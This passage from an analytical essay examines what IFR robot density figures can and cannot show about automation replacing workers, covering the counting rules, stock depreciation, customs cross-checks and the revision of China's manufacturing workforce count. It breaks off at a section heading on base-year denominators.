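# What robot density statistics can and cannot show about labor substitution

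## What is robot density?

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 people employed, usually in manufacturing. For this purpose, an industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes, used in industrial automation. A typical example is a mechanical arm that welds car bodies or loads a press. Density can cover a whole country's manufacturing or a single industry within it.

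The main publisher of robot density figures is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association that releases them each year in its *World Robotics* report. According to the IFR's *Global robot statistics*, its statistical department collects data from robot suppliers around the world, either directly or through national robotics associations. The IFR therefore counts robots mostly when they are sold, rather than in the factories that use them. It reports the number that go into use each year by country, type, industry and application, and estimates how many are in operation at the end of the year. Some of its series go back to 1993.

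The employment figures in the ratio come from other organizations. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026), which republishes the series on a different scale, lists the OECD, the International Labour Organization, Eurostat and national statistics offices as the sources for employment. Every density figure therefore combines an industry association's estimate of robots with a government's or international agency's estimate of employees.

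### How the ratio works

The IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) reports that 393,700 robots were at work in US factories in 2024. The federation later published a density of 307 for the same year. Together, these figures imply that the calculation used a workforce of about 12.8 million people.

393,700 robots ÷ 12,820,000 workers × 10,000 ≈ 307

That is about one robot for every 33 workers. The ratio can rise because factories add robots or because they lose workers. If American factories had 10% more robots and the same workforce, density would be 338. With the same robots and 10% fewer workers, it would be 341. The workers might have left because of a slump, a plant moving abroad or a wave of retirements, but the increase could still be mistaken for automation.

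Dividing by the workforce also changes how countries rank. At the end of 2024 China had 2,027,190 industrial robots, 43% of the world total, according to the IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). That was about five times the American stock, yet China's density was little more than half the American one. Singapore, by contrast, ranks second in the world in density with a modest number of robots because it has few manufacturing workers.

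### A "barometer" of automation

The IFR presents robot density as a gauge of automation in general. Its then president, Marina Bill, called it "a key indicator of automation adoption" in the IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022). Bill's successor, Takayuki Ito, called it a "barometer" in the IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024). By June 2026 the IFR went further in *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*, which gave the American "degree of automation", as measured by robot density, as 307 robots per 10,000 workers.

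In the explanatory note under its releases, the IFR describes the number of employees as "a measure of economic size", which puts the robot stocks of large and small countries on a uniform base. On this account, the formula includes workers for much the same reason that GDP per head includes population, which is to adjust for size, and not because robots have replaced or could replace them.

The distinction tends to get lost when others report the figure. The Swedish electronics site Evertiq ran the latest figures under the headline *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (Evertiq, 2026), meaning "Only four countries have a more robotized industry than Sweden". The World Economic Forum (2020) published a graphic of the countries with "the highest density of robot workers", a caption that implies robots are substitutes for employees.

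Governments use robot density to set targets and to compare their countries with others. China aimed to be among the ten countries with the highest density by 2020, the World Economic Forum article noted, after rising from 25 robots per 10,000 workers in 2013 to 97 in 2017. The IFR recorded its entry into the top ten in 2019 but, after a change in the Chinese employment data, ranked it only 22nd for 2024. In June 2026, Sergei Katyrin, head of Russia's national chamber of commerce, compared the country's 40 robots with South Korea's 1,061 while discussing President Putin's goal of a sharp increase in robotization. He then turned immediately to Russia's lag in labor productivity, Aleksandr Mironov reported for the broadcaster Vesti. Katyrin described the figures as robots per 10,000 working people, not per 10,000 manufacturing workers, which is a large difference in any country where most people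 work in other sectors.

### The latest figures

In November 2026, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) released its robot density figures for 2025. The world average was 152, and South Korea, Singapore and Germany ranked highest. The Spanish trade magazine Interempresas published more of the national figures in *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, and Evertiq published those for the Nordic countries. The 2024 figures below come from the IFR's April 2026 release.

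| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 132 | 152 | +15% |
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 | −13% |
| Singapore | 818 | 873 | +7% |
| Germany | 449 | 469 | +4% |
| Japan | 446 | 452 | +1% |
| Sweden | 377 | 392 | +4% |
| Denmark | 329 | 352 | +7% |
| United States | 307 | 323 | +5% |
| European Union | 231 | 240 | +4% |
| China | 166 | 193 | +16% |

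Two of these rows are odd. South Korea's density fell by an eighth in a year, and Interempresas gives no reason for it. Korean factories had been installing around 31,000 robots a year since 2019 and installed 30,000 in 2025, so a sudden disappearance of machines seems unlikely. My best guess is that the employment data or the estimate of the robot stock changed.

The IFR called its world average of 152 a new peak, although it had published 162 for 2023, before it adopted a much larger count of Chinese workers. The world's stock of robots grew by 9% in 2025 while density grew by 15%, so the number of workers in the calculation must have shrunk by about 5%, either because factories employed fewer people or because the statistics behind the count had changed. The 15% rise therefore overstates the growth in robot use.

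### Stock and flow

The number of robots in operation is a stock, and the number installed in a year is a flow. The IFR reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025 and that the operational stock reached 5 million. The stock grew by only about 400,000 because the other 200,000 or so new robots offset old ones that had dropped out of the estimate.

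Density is based on the stock of robots in use, so it can rise while purchases fall. Japanese installations dropped 19% in 2025 and German sales dropped 8%, yet density went up in both countries. Installations are the better guide to what firms are doing now, because density reflects more than a decade of earlier decisions. Neither strictly measures new automation, since a firm that replaces a worn-out welding robot adds one installation without automating anything new.

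### From robots to jobs

A task is a single piece of work, such as tightening a bolt or checking a weld. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a robot usually takes over only some of them. When machines or software take over tasks that workers used to do, economists call it *task displacement*.

Displacement reduces the need for labor in the tasks that machines take over, but total employment does not necessarily fall. When automation lowers costs, a firm may cut its prices, sell more and need more people for the tasks machines cannot do. Its customers may also spend what they save on other goods that people make. Economists call this extra demand for labor the *productivity effect*. New tasks for people also appear, such as programming and maintaining the robots, which is called *reinstatement*. Whether these two effects outweigh displacement in a given place is an empirical question.

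A hypothetical factory has 100 workers and no robots. It buys ten robots, which take over tasks equal to the work of 30 people. Lower costs bring in more orders, so the factory hires 12 assemblers and packers. It also hires 8 people to program and repair the robots. The gross loss is 30 jobs and the net loss is 10. With ten robots and 90 workers, the factory has a density of 1,111 robots per 10,000 workers.

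If the orders had never come and the firm had hired nobody, the gross loss would still be 30, but density would be 1,429 because only 70 workers would remain. If business had boomed and brought the workforce back to 100, density would be 1,000. The robots do the same work in all three cases, so density differs only because of later changes in employment, which depend on customer demand as much as on the robots.

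Suppose a rival opens a new plant with ten robots and 90 workers from its first day. Its density is also 1,111, but nobody there has lost a job to a robot. The rival may well have taken business from older plants and caused job losses at those plants, perhaps in another country.

### The inference and what it needs

Much of the public interest in robot density rests on the inference that more robots per worker means more workers replaced. The inference has some basis, since firms often buy robots to save labor, and a country with almost no robots cannot have lost many jobs to them at home.

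A little algebra shows what the inference leaves out. Let *d* be robot density and let *k* be the average number of workers whose tasks each robot has taken over. Then for every 10,000 people now employed, robots have displaced

*k* × *d* workers.

At the American density of 307, if *k* is 1, robots have displaced the equivalent of 307 workers for every 10,000 now in manufacturing, or about 3%. If *k* is 3, the number is 921, or about 9%. Density statistics provide *d* but not *k*, which has to come from another kind of study. Even a good estimate of *k* would give only gross displacement, before counting the productivity effect and reinstatement.

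If *k* were the same in every country and year, robot density could be used to compare displacement without knowing *k*. A country with twice the density of another would have twice the displacement. This comparison is valid only if several conditions hold at once.

- The robots in the count must be the machines that do the displacing. A single-purpose packing line, or software that processes invoices, can take over a great deal of work without adding one unit to the stock.
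- The workers in the count must be the right ones. If one country counts only the staff of larger companies and another counts everyone who works in manufacturing, the first will look more automated with the same factories.
- The countries must have comparable industries. The IFR itself links South Korea's lead to its electronics and car makers, since those two industries are the largest buyers of robots. A country that specializes in clothing or furniture could automate eagerly and still rank low.
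- The robots must be of comparable quality. The statistics count a small, slow arm from twenty years ago and a fast one with machine vision as one robot each, though the second may do several times the work.
- The number of workers replaced per robot must be stable, from place to place and from year to year. There is not much reason to expect this. The first robot on a welding line may take over the work of several people, and the robot that succeeds it fifteen years later takes over the work of a robot.

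## Which machines are counted, and for how long?

Whether a machine adds to robot density depends on a definition in ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The IFR follows the 2021 edition with some changes, which Müller (2025) explains in the methods chapter of the federation's yearbook, *World Robotics 2025*. Christopher Müller, who directs the IFR's statistical department, says the figures are meant to inform the robotics industry about itself. Other people have used them to measure how much human work machines have taken over.

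### The definition, clause by clause

An industrial robot must be *automatically controlled*, meaning it carries out a task program by itself. If a person steers the arm with a joystick or push buttons, ISO calls it a robotic device, and the IFR does not count it.

An industrial robot must be *reprogrammable*, meaning that users can change its motions without altering its mechanics, and *multipurpose*, meaning that they can convert it to a different application, altering the mechanics if necessary. The 2021 edition of ISO 8373 no longer explains either word, so the IFR still relies on the 2012 edition for both. A welding arm that could be converted to stack boxes meets both requirements. Conveyors, elevators, and weaving and knitting machines do not, because they cannot switch to other tasks, or need an operator, or both, according to *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider,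 2021), a survey of the IFR's data. Robot density therefore omits some machines that replace workers, such as the power loom.

The machine must also be a *manipulator* with *three or more axes*. A manipulator consists of segments that turn or slide against one another, and an axis is a direction in which the machine can move. The gripper or welding torch at the end is not part of the manipulator. A cart that drives across a factory floor but cannot pick anything up does not qualify. The robot may be fixed in place or mobile, so an arm that travels along a rail qualifies.

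ISO does not say where the *industrial environment* in the last clause ends and a workshop or laboratory begins, and the IFR decides by mechanical design. It counts every robot whose build is typical of industry, such as a jointed arm, whatever job the robot does. It therefore counts a robot arm that serves drinks in a bar as an industrial robot, and counts it again as a service robot. The IFR has listed such machines under their own heading only since the data for 2024.

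The IFR also excludes what it calls dedicated industrial robots, which are designed for one machine and run by that machine's controller. Its examples are equipment for loading machine tools, assembly equipment for circuit boards, handlers for integrated circuits, and automated storage and retrieval systems. It counts wafer handlers in chip factories because they have their own controllers.

This distinction therefore has little to do with labor. Two arms can load identical lathes and do the work of the same number of people, but the IFR counts only an arm that has its own controller, not one that the lathe controls. Density can even rise without any new automation. When a factory replaces a lathe's built-in loader with a free-standing arm, the robot stock grows by one, even though the loading was already automated.

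The IFR also omits robots that a firm builds for its own use. It counts only robots that suppliers sell on the open market, as Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) note in the journal version of *Tracking the Rise of Robots*. A carmaker that built its own welding arms would look less automated than a rival that bought equivalent ones.

### Amazon's million robots

Amazon has a large fleet of robots that the count leaves out. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose low, wheeled robots slide under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker. Employees who used to walk the aisles now stand at a station and pick items as the shelves arrive. By the end of 2019 Amazon had more than 200,000 of these robots, according to Jurkat and colleagues.

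In October 2026 Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon Robotics, said Amazon's fleet had more than a million robots. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese account of Dresser's interview with the technology site Ars Technica, adds that most of them move goods. Amazon had only a few thousand arms that can grasp products or parcels, although it planned to more than double that number during 2026.

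The IFR classes autonomous mobile robots as service robots and reports them in a separate publication. Amazon's mobile robots would be left out of the industrial count even if the company sold them to everyone, because they lack the three axes or the ability to manipulate objects. Jurkat and colleagues are therefore right that Amazon is a misplaced example when critics cite it as a firm whose robots are missing from the IFR data because it makes them for itself.

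The fleet equals about a fifth of the 5 million industrial robots that the IFR counts worldwide. Amazon has more than 1.5 million full-time and part-time employees, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same expansion. That makes roughly 6,700 robots per 10,000 employees, about six times the density of South Korean factories. If the company has 5,000 arms, its density by something like the IFR's definition is 33. The comparison is loose because many of those employees don't work in warehouses, but the two figures for Amazon differ by a factor of about 200.

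Even Amazon's robotic arms would not appear in the usual headline figure, because it covers only factories and the arms work in warehouses. Whether the IFR counts an arm at all depends on whether Amazon bought it from an outside supplier or built it itself.

The robots left out of the count have almost completely taken over one task, walking to the shelf. The arms still pass some work back to people. Huxiu reported that in early 2025 Vulcan, an arm that reaches into high and low shelf compartments, could not plan a pick for about 19% of requests, and those items went to human workers. When Vulcan did reach for an item, it succeeded 4,690 times out of 5,157.

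### Arms on wheels, guided carts and humanoids

Some manufacturers now mount a robot arm on a mobile robot, so that one machine can fetch a part and place it. The IFR counts the arm as one industrial robot and the platform as one service robot, in separate statistics. The machine therefore raises robot density by the same amount as an arm bolted to the floor, even though it also carries parts.

Automated guided vehicles follow markers or a fixed path. Because they do not find their own way, ISO classifies them as robotic devices rather than robots. The service-robot volume of *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025) counts robotic devices only in a few fields, such as surgery, home care and rescue work. A guided cart that replaced a forklift driver should therefore appear in neither the industrial-robot nor the service-robot statistics.

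The service robot figures cannot fill the gap. Suppliers sold 117,500 robots for transport and logistics in 2025, about one for every five industrial robots that factories installed, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an IFR release republished by LiveNews.co.nz. But that number covers only a sample of 238 suppliers, and the IFR does not scale it up to the whole industry. The sample changes every year, and the IFR strongly discourages combining the annual reports. Without comparable years, nobody can use these reports to calculate the stock of mobile robots or their density.

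Humanoids are harder to classify. One that works autonomously in a factory seems to meet most of the ISO clauses, since its arms have many axes and people can program it for different jobs. If a person controls it remotely, it is a robotic device. Under a literal reading of the rule for arms on platforms, its arms might count as industrial robots and its legs as a service robot.

The IFR has avoided the puzzle by asking about humanoids separately. Its March 2026 call for data lists three annual surveys, for industrial, service and humanoid robots. To qualify for the *Humanoid Robot Survey*, a machine needs a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception, and either legs or wheels. The form also has a checkbox for machines that work without remote control.

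Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (those taller than 140 centimeters) in 2025, and the IFR reported them with service robots. That number is equal to a little over 1% of the year's industrial robot installations, so for now, counting humanoids as industrial robots would hardly change density. The classification would matter a great deal if factories began buying hundreds of thousands of them.

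### How the numbers reach the IFR

Each supplier that reports to the IFR fills in two questionnaires on its annual installations, one by country and application and the other by country and customer industry. Each questionnaire has six sheets, one for each mechanical type of robot. The IFR's constitution obliges member companies to report, and the federation invites all others to do so.

The IFR uses national associations' figures to check suppliers' reports and to add companies that did not report, after removing robots counted twice. It then withholds any figure based on fewer than four companies, which moves some robots into an "unspecified" industry category.

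Müller considers the coverage nearly complete, and Jurkat and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 90% of the world market. That estimate comes from research published by 2020, before Chinese makers overtook foreign suppliers in their home market. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 robots installed in Chinese factories in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). China's robot association can, for legal reasons, report only on its own members. Chinese makers outside the association are counted only if they report to the IFR themselves, so the statistics could easily miss some robots in China, the largest market.

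The main indicator is supposed to be installations, but many suppliers know only when and where they shipped a robot, so the IFR accepts shipments instead. Müller describes how shipments can misstate installations, depending on the route the robot takes. When a producer sells directly to a factory, the shipment is a good substitute, since factories seldom store robots or send them abroad.

Many robots go first to system integrators, companies that build production cells from robots and other equipment. An integrator may hold a robot for months and then export the finished cell. Robots sold through retailers are even harder to track, because the producer usually does not know who bought them or for what purpose.

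Suppose a German integrator buys 50 robots, builds a welding line with them and sells it to a plant in Slovakia. If the supplier reports the shipment, all 50 robots count as installed in Germany. Because the IFR computes the stock from these reports, Germany's density will be too high, and Slovakia's too low, for the next 12 years.

Customs records offer only a poor outside check on IFR installation data. Jurkat and colleagues compared IFR installations with robot imports in the United Nations' trade statistics, subtracting robots that a country re-exported. The correlation was 0.81 when they measured imports in money, but only 0.29 when they counted machines.

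Customs recorded about 33,700 robots a year for Malaysia, while the IFR recorded only 684. For Singapore, customs recorded 16,581 and the IFR 1,081. If the customs figures were right, Singapore would have installed 15 times as many robots as its density implies.

Some customs counts are probably wrong, since some countries report quantities in kilograms or even liters. Jurkat and colleagues found the gap between customs and IFR figures for Malaysia hard to explain. Customs data also miss every robot that a country makes for itself, which is why they fall short of the IFR's numbers in Germany, Italy and South Korea. In China, customs data showed more robots than the IFR until around 2015 and far fewer afterwards, with a shortfall of 106,637 in 2017 alone. Jurkat and colleagues see this as a possible sign of China's growing ability to make its own robots.

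### Twelve years, then nothing

Nobody tracks how many robots are still running, so the IFR assumes that every robot works for 12 years and is then retired. The operational stock at the end of a year is the sum of that year's installations and those of the 11 years before. Economists call this pattern "one-hoss shay" depreciation, after a carriage in a poem that ran perfectly until it fell to pieces.

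About 200,000 robots dropped out of the world estimate in 2025. Outside Japan, these were the robots that suppliers had reported for 2013. Some had surely been scrapped years earlier, and others are still in use.

The limited evidence on how long robots last suggests that the IFR's 12-year assumption could be too short or too long. A pilot study in 2000 by the IFR and a United Nations commission, conducted among major manufacturers, suggested an average closer to 15 years. Tax rules assume five years in the United States and five or six in Germany. Müller thinks the tax figures are too low because owners can refurbish robots and keep using them, but expects the cheap robots of recent years to last less than five years. The IFR will keep the 12-year rule because it sees no feasible way to observe the actual stock.

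The main alternative is the *perpetual inventory method*, the standard way to estimate a stock of capital. It removes a fixed share of the stock every year and adds the new installations:

*R*ₜ = (1 − *δ*) × *R*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ

Here *R*ₜ is the stock at the end of year *t*, *I*ₜ is the number of robots installed that year, and *δ* is the depreciation rate. Suppose a country with no robots installs 100 a year for 12 years. Its final stock is 1,200 under the IFR rule but 718 with 10% depreciation, because the first year's 100 robots count as about 31 by the end, the second year's as about 35, and so on up to the newest 100.

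The choice of method affects both the levels and the comparisons between countries. The table shows three countries that each installed 1,200 robots over 12 years, but at different times.

| Installations | IFR rule | 5% a year | 10% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 a year in years 1–6, then none | 1,200 | 779 | 498 | 313 |
| 100 a year throughout | 1,200 | 919 | 718 | 572 |
| None in years 1–6, then 200 a year | 1,200 | 1,060 | 937 | 830 |

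Under the IFR rule, the three countries have the same robot stock. With 10% depreciation, the country that bought its robots recently has almost twice the stock of the one that stopped buying. If the IFR switched to depreciation, the stock of a country like China, where installations have grown quickly, would therefore rise relative to those of older industrial countries.

### Is the implied depreciation too low?

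Anyone who knows the stock and the installations can also solve the formula for *δ*, the depreciation rate that the IFR's figures imply. Jurkat and colleagues did this for 1993 to 2019 and found an average of about 4% a year for individual countries and about 7% for the world.

The latest figures imply a similar rate. Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025) reported a world stock of 4,664,000 robots at the end of 2024. About 600,000 installations in 2025 and a stock of about 5 million at the end of that year imply a retirement rate between 4% and 6%, depending on how the IFR rounded the stock.

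Growth in installations explains much of the low removal rate. If installations were the same every year, one robot in 12 would leave the count annually, a rate of 8.3%. But installations have grown about 7% a year, roughly doubling in a decade. The robots that reach the age limit therefore come from a year when factories bought far fewer, and the implied rate drops to about 5.6%. Countries with short records have still lower rates. If a country's data start in 2005 with no robots, the IFR removes none until 2017.

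Economists have two objections to the method. Most work on growth and productivity assumes that equipment loses value continuously as it wears and better models appear, but the IFR counts a robot in full until the end of its twelfth year. The method's equivalent depreciation rate of 4 to 7% a year is also near the bottom of the range that researchers consider plausible for robots. For a 2018 study of robots and productivity, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels took the IFR's first stock figure for each country and recalculated the later years with depreciation rates of 5, 10 and 15%. The 5% version comes closest to the IFR's own series. A five-year tax life corresponds to 20% a year.

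The objection is strong if the stock is meant to measure capital, because an old robot is worth much less than a new one, but weaker if the question is how many workers' tasks the robots perform. A robot that has welded the same door frame for 11 years does as much of a welder's work as it did on its first day, so counting it as a third of a robot understates its work. The IFR's assumption of full service is therefore reasonable for that purpose. Its assumption that service ends suddenly is doubtful, since robots break down, move to other plants or become obsolete at different ages.

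The perpetual inventory method also needs complete records of installations. Starting with the data for 2014, the IFR has sometimes shown zero installations for a small country to protect a supplier's confidentiality, even as the published stock went up. A researcher who uses those zeros in the formula will undercount the country's robots.

Robots reaching the 12-year age limit are an unlikely cause of the odd fall in South Korea's density. Under the 12-year rule, the Korean stock could have shrunk in 2025 only if factories had installed more robots in 2013 than the 30,000 they added in 2025. Jurkat and colleagues put the country's average at about 19,500 installations a year in the decades before 2020.

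### Breaks in the national series

Japan's robot association calculates the country's stock itself instead of following the 12-year rule. Jurkat and colleagues found that its figure was roughly the sum of ten years' installations. If purchases were steady, a 12-year sum would be a fifth larger. Even half that increase would have raised Japan's density in 2025 from 452 to about 497, above Germany's 469.

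Older Japanese figures are too high by international standards because, until 2000, Japan included dedicated industrial robots, the machine-bound equipment that the IFR excludes elsewhere. Japan dropped them from new installations in 2001, when the IFR's sources harmonized their definitions. The old machines stayed in the stock until they reached the age limit, so the figures became comparable only around 2010. A reader unaware of this could mistake the removal of these machines from the stock during that decade for Japan giving up on automation.

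The IFR has no separate series for the United States before 2011. Suppliers shipped robots for the whole continent to the United States first and then exported some to Canada and Mexico, so the IFR's figures for those years cover all of North America. Before 2004, the figures included only companies that belonged to the North American association.

In 2025 American factories installed almost 38,500 robots, Canadian factories almost 4,000 and Mexican factories fewer than 5,200, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Dividing the combined total by the number of American workers alone would overstate the American installation rate by about 24%.

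Jurkat and colleagues suggest splitting the early combined totals by each country's share in later years. This works only if the shares were stable, which recent figures give some reason to doubt. In 2025, American installations grew by 12% while Mexican installations fell for the third year in a row. The figures for Australia and New Zealand before 2005 need the same correction. Austria, Taiwan and South Korea have years when the recorded robot stock is zero in every industry, although factories were installing robots. Russia's early figures come from Soviet data that statisticians later reclassified, and the economists left Russia and Japan out of their country averages.

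## Which workers are in the denominator?

National density series can also break when the way workers are counted changes. In November 2024 the International Federation of Robotics ranked China third in the world for 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, ahead of Germany (429), Japan (419) and the United States (295). In April 2026 the federation ranked China 22nd for 2024, with 166. Yet China's factories installed another 295,000 robots during 2024, and their stock grew from about 1.76 million to about 2.03 million.

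The IFR changed its count of Chinese workers for 2024, using updated figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics. In the IFR's earlier *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*, Takayuki Ito, then its president, had praised China for reaching a high density "despite a huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people". With the updated figures, the federation said that China needs so many robots to achieve a high density because its workforce is huge.

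### Where the 37 million came from

Before the revision, the blogger ameliakmichael had tried to find the source of the 37 million figure in a post titled *China's Robot Density is Overstated*. Dividing a country's robot stock by its density gives the number of workers the IFR must have used. For the United States in 2023, the result was 12.9 million, which matched the Current Employment Statistics, the government's monthly survey of employers. For Japan in 2024, it was 10.1 million, close to the OECD's 10.5 million. For China, the nearest match was the Chinese Statistical Yearbook's count of manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", which was 35.778 million in 2023.

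That category leaves out private companies and rural ones. The robot count includes both, because suppliers report sales to any factory, whoever owns it. If the blogger is right, the IFR was dividing the robots in all of Chinese manufacturing by about a third of its workers.

The match is not exact, since 35.778 million workers would have given a density of 492. The IFR may have used a different year or a slightly different series, and ameliakmichael had no access to the paid reports that might explain the choice. The IFR's later switch to a much larger official count supports the main point.

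### Who is in the new count

When the IFR published its density figure of 166, the blogger noted how close it was to his or her own estimate of 167. The match is a coincidence, because the blogger used the 2023 robot stock and a workforce of 105 million, while the IFR's figure is for 2024, when the stock was 15% larger. The IFR must therefore have used a larger workforce.

2,027,190 robots ÷ 166 × 10,000 ≈ 122 million workers

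The most likely source is China's economic census for the end of 2023. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024) gives 104.8 million manufacturing workers in legal entities (companies and other registered organizations) and another 18.4 million in self-employed units.

| Chinese manufacturing workers | Number, 2023 | Density with the 2024 robot stock |
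|---|---|---|
| Urban non-private units only | 35.8 million | 567 |
| All legal entities | 104.8 million | 193 |
| Legal entities and self-employed units | 123.2 million | 165 |

The IFR reported that China's density rose 17% in 2024, which implies about 142 for 2023 on the new basis. Dividing the 2023 robot stock by 123.2 million workers gives a similar figure, 143. The original 2023 figure of 470 was therefore more than three times as high as the IFR's later standard implies.

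The 5.1 million self-employed units in Chinese manufacturing had an average of 3.6 people each, compared with 26 in a legal entity, so few of them probably have much use for a welding robot. They still belong in a measure of the whole sector, because their owners and helpers do manufacturing work that a machine could take over.

The American figure seems to leave out the self-employed, since the survey it matches covers only workers on a payroll. Without the self-employed, China's density for 2024 would be 193, against 307 for the United States. China's revised figure of 166 therefore makes the American lead look larger than it is.

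The number 193 appeared again in November 2026, as China's official robot density for 2025. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) almost certainly still counted the self-employed, although Interempresas reported that it had based the figure on the economic census, which might suggest otherwise. Without the self-employed, the denominator is 104.8 million workers, and a density of 193 requires about 2.02 million robots. That is no more than the year before, yet the IFR recorded 354,000 new installations in China in 2025. With them, the denominator is 122 million workers, and the same density requires about 2.35 million robots, roughly the total expected after adding a year of installations and removing the oldest machines.

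### What the recount did to the rankings

Because China is so large, the recount lowered the world average from 162 for 2023 to 132 for 2024. The robot stock grew by 8.9% over the same year, to 4,663,773, according to the IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). The workforce in the calculation must therefore have risen from about 264 million to about 353 million. China accounts for about 85 million of the 89 million increase.

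If the IFR had kept its old count of Chinese workers, the world average would have risen to about 174. If it had applied the new count to both years, the average would have risen from about 122 to 132. The 152 for 2025 is therefore a record on the new basis. China's count hardly changed that year, so the drop of roughly 20 million in the world workforce used to calculate the figure must come from other countries.

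In June 2026 the IFR noted that the United States had risen two ranks, from tenth in the 2023 ranking to eighth in the 2024 ranking, and was ahead of China. The United States gained one of those ranks because China dropped out of the top ten, which would have happened without any change in American factories.

Jeff Burnstein, president of the American robotics trade group A3, told The Robot Report that China was likely to advance quickly at its current pace of adoption. China rose three places in the following year's ranking, to 19th for 2025.

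The revision affected growth rates less than levels. China's density grew by 17% in 2023 on the old count and by 17% in 2024 on the new one. An undercount that misses the same share of workers every year inflates the level of density without affecting its growth. Joining the two series, however, creates a false trend. Evertiq reported growth of 147% between 2020 and 2025, which puts the revised figure for 2020 at about 78. The IFR had originally published 97 for 2017. A chart that used both figures would show Chinese factories becoming less automated between 2017 and 2020, even though their robot stock was growing.

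The recount changes the share of workers that Chinese robots have replaced, but not the number. If each of the 2.03 million robots took over the work of three people, together they replaced 6.1 million, which is 16% of 37 million workers or 5% of 122 million.

### Rising density with no new robots

Recounts are rare, but employment changes every year. Suppose a country has 100,000 robots and 5 million manufacturing workers, a density of 200 robots per 10,000 workers. If some factories close and others move abroad, and the workforce falls to 4 million while the number of robots stays the same, density rises 25%, to 250.

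Under the IFR's 12-year rule, a robot in a closed factory stays in the stock until it reaches the age limit. Employment growth can also hide automation. If a country with 100,000 robots and 5 million workers added 20,000 robots while its workforce grew to 6 million, density would remain 200 robots per 10,000 workers.

Robot density grows at roughly the growth rate of the robot stock minus the growth rate of employment. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024) shows that the workforce of industrial companies, including mines and utilities, shrank by only 0.8% between 2018 and 2023. Nearly all of the increase in China's density over those years must therefore have come from growth in the robot stock.

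Employment data probably also explain the odd fall in South Korea's density in 2025. Korea had 8.4% of the world's robots in 2024, or about 392,000. If its factories add about 30,000 a year and 19,500 reach the age limit, in line with average installations before 2020, the stock grows by a little over 10,000 a year. The published densities then imply these workforces:

| South Korea | Published density | Approximate robot stock | Implied workers |
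|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,012 | 381,000 | 3.76 million |
| 2024 | 1,220 | 392,000 | 3.21 million |
| 2025 | 1,066 | 402,000 | 3.77 million |

Korean factories are very unlikely to have lost more than half a million workers in one year and hired as many the next. The simplest explanation for the odd figure of 1,220 is that the employment data for that year covered fewer people.

The problem is more serious when people use density to explain job losses, because employment is then part of both the supposed cause and the effect. In this made-up example, three regions each have a constant 10,000 robots.

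| Region | Workers before | Workers after | Density before | Density after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 500,000 | 600,000 | 200 | 167 |
| Stable | 500,000 | 500,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Shrinking | 500,000 | 400,000 | 200 | 250 |

Density rose where jobs disappeared and fell where employers were hiring, even though no region in the country had added a robot. Correlating the changes in density and employment would therefore show a perfect match between apparent increases in robots and job losses.

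### Four ways to count labor

Publishers of density figures use "employees" and "persons employed" interchangeably. Our World in Data uses one term in the title of its series and the other in the description. In labor statistics, employees are people who work for an employer for pay. Persons employed also include the self-employed and relatives who help in a family business. The denominator can instead be hours worked, usually converted into full-time jobs, or employment in one chosen year, held fixed for every later year.

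The differences matter most when the form of employment changes. Imagine a country with 1,000 robots, 50,000 factory employees and 5,000 self-employed manufacturers, all working full time. The table shows its robot density after each of several changes, each applied separately to this starting position. It assumes that statisticians assign workers to the industry of whoever pays them, and that they count persons and hours through household surveys that also capture informal work. Base-year employment is the 55,000 persons employed at the start.

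| Change | Per 10,000 employees | Per 10,000 persons employed | Per 10,000 full-time equivalents | Per 10,000 base-year workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 200 | 182 | 182 | 182 |
| 5,000 employees move to an agency or service contractor | 222 | 200 | 200 | 182 |
| 10,000 employees go half-time | 200 | 182 | 200 | 182 |
| 5,000 employees go off the books | 222 | 182 | 182 | 182 |
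| Factories lay off 5,000 employees | 222 | 200 | 200 | 182 |
| Factories add 100 robots | 220 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

When a factory switches to agency work, the same people may stay at the same machines, but their employer is now a staffing company, which belongs to the service sector. If 5,000 workers move this way, manufacturing appears to have lost 5,000 workers, and density rises in all three current measures. Density also rises when a factory outsources its cleaning or canteen to a service contractor. If the contractor is another manufacturer in the same country, the jobs stay in the denominator and density does not change, but if it is abroad, they drop out.

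Part-time work affects only the hours-based measure. That can be an advantage, because a firm may respond to a robot by shortening shifts, which a headcount would miss. But hours are also more volatile than headcount. Whenever a recession hits, factories cut overtime before they cut staff, so density per hour would jump.

Informal work distorts robot density most in countries where many small workshops keep no payroll. A count of employees misses the people who work there and makes the country look more automated than it is. Persons employed is the better denominator for comparing such a country with a richer one, provided the figures come from a survey that reaches informal workers. China's self-employed units cause a mild form of the same problem.

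### Fixing the denominator at a base year

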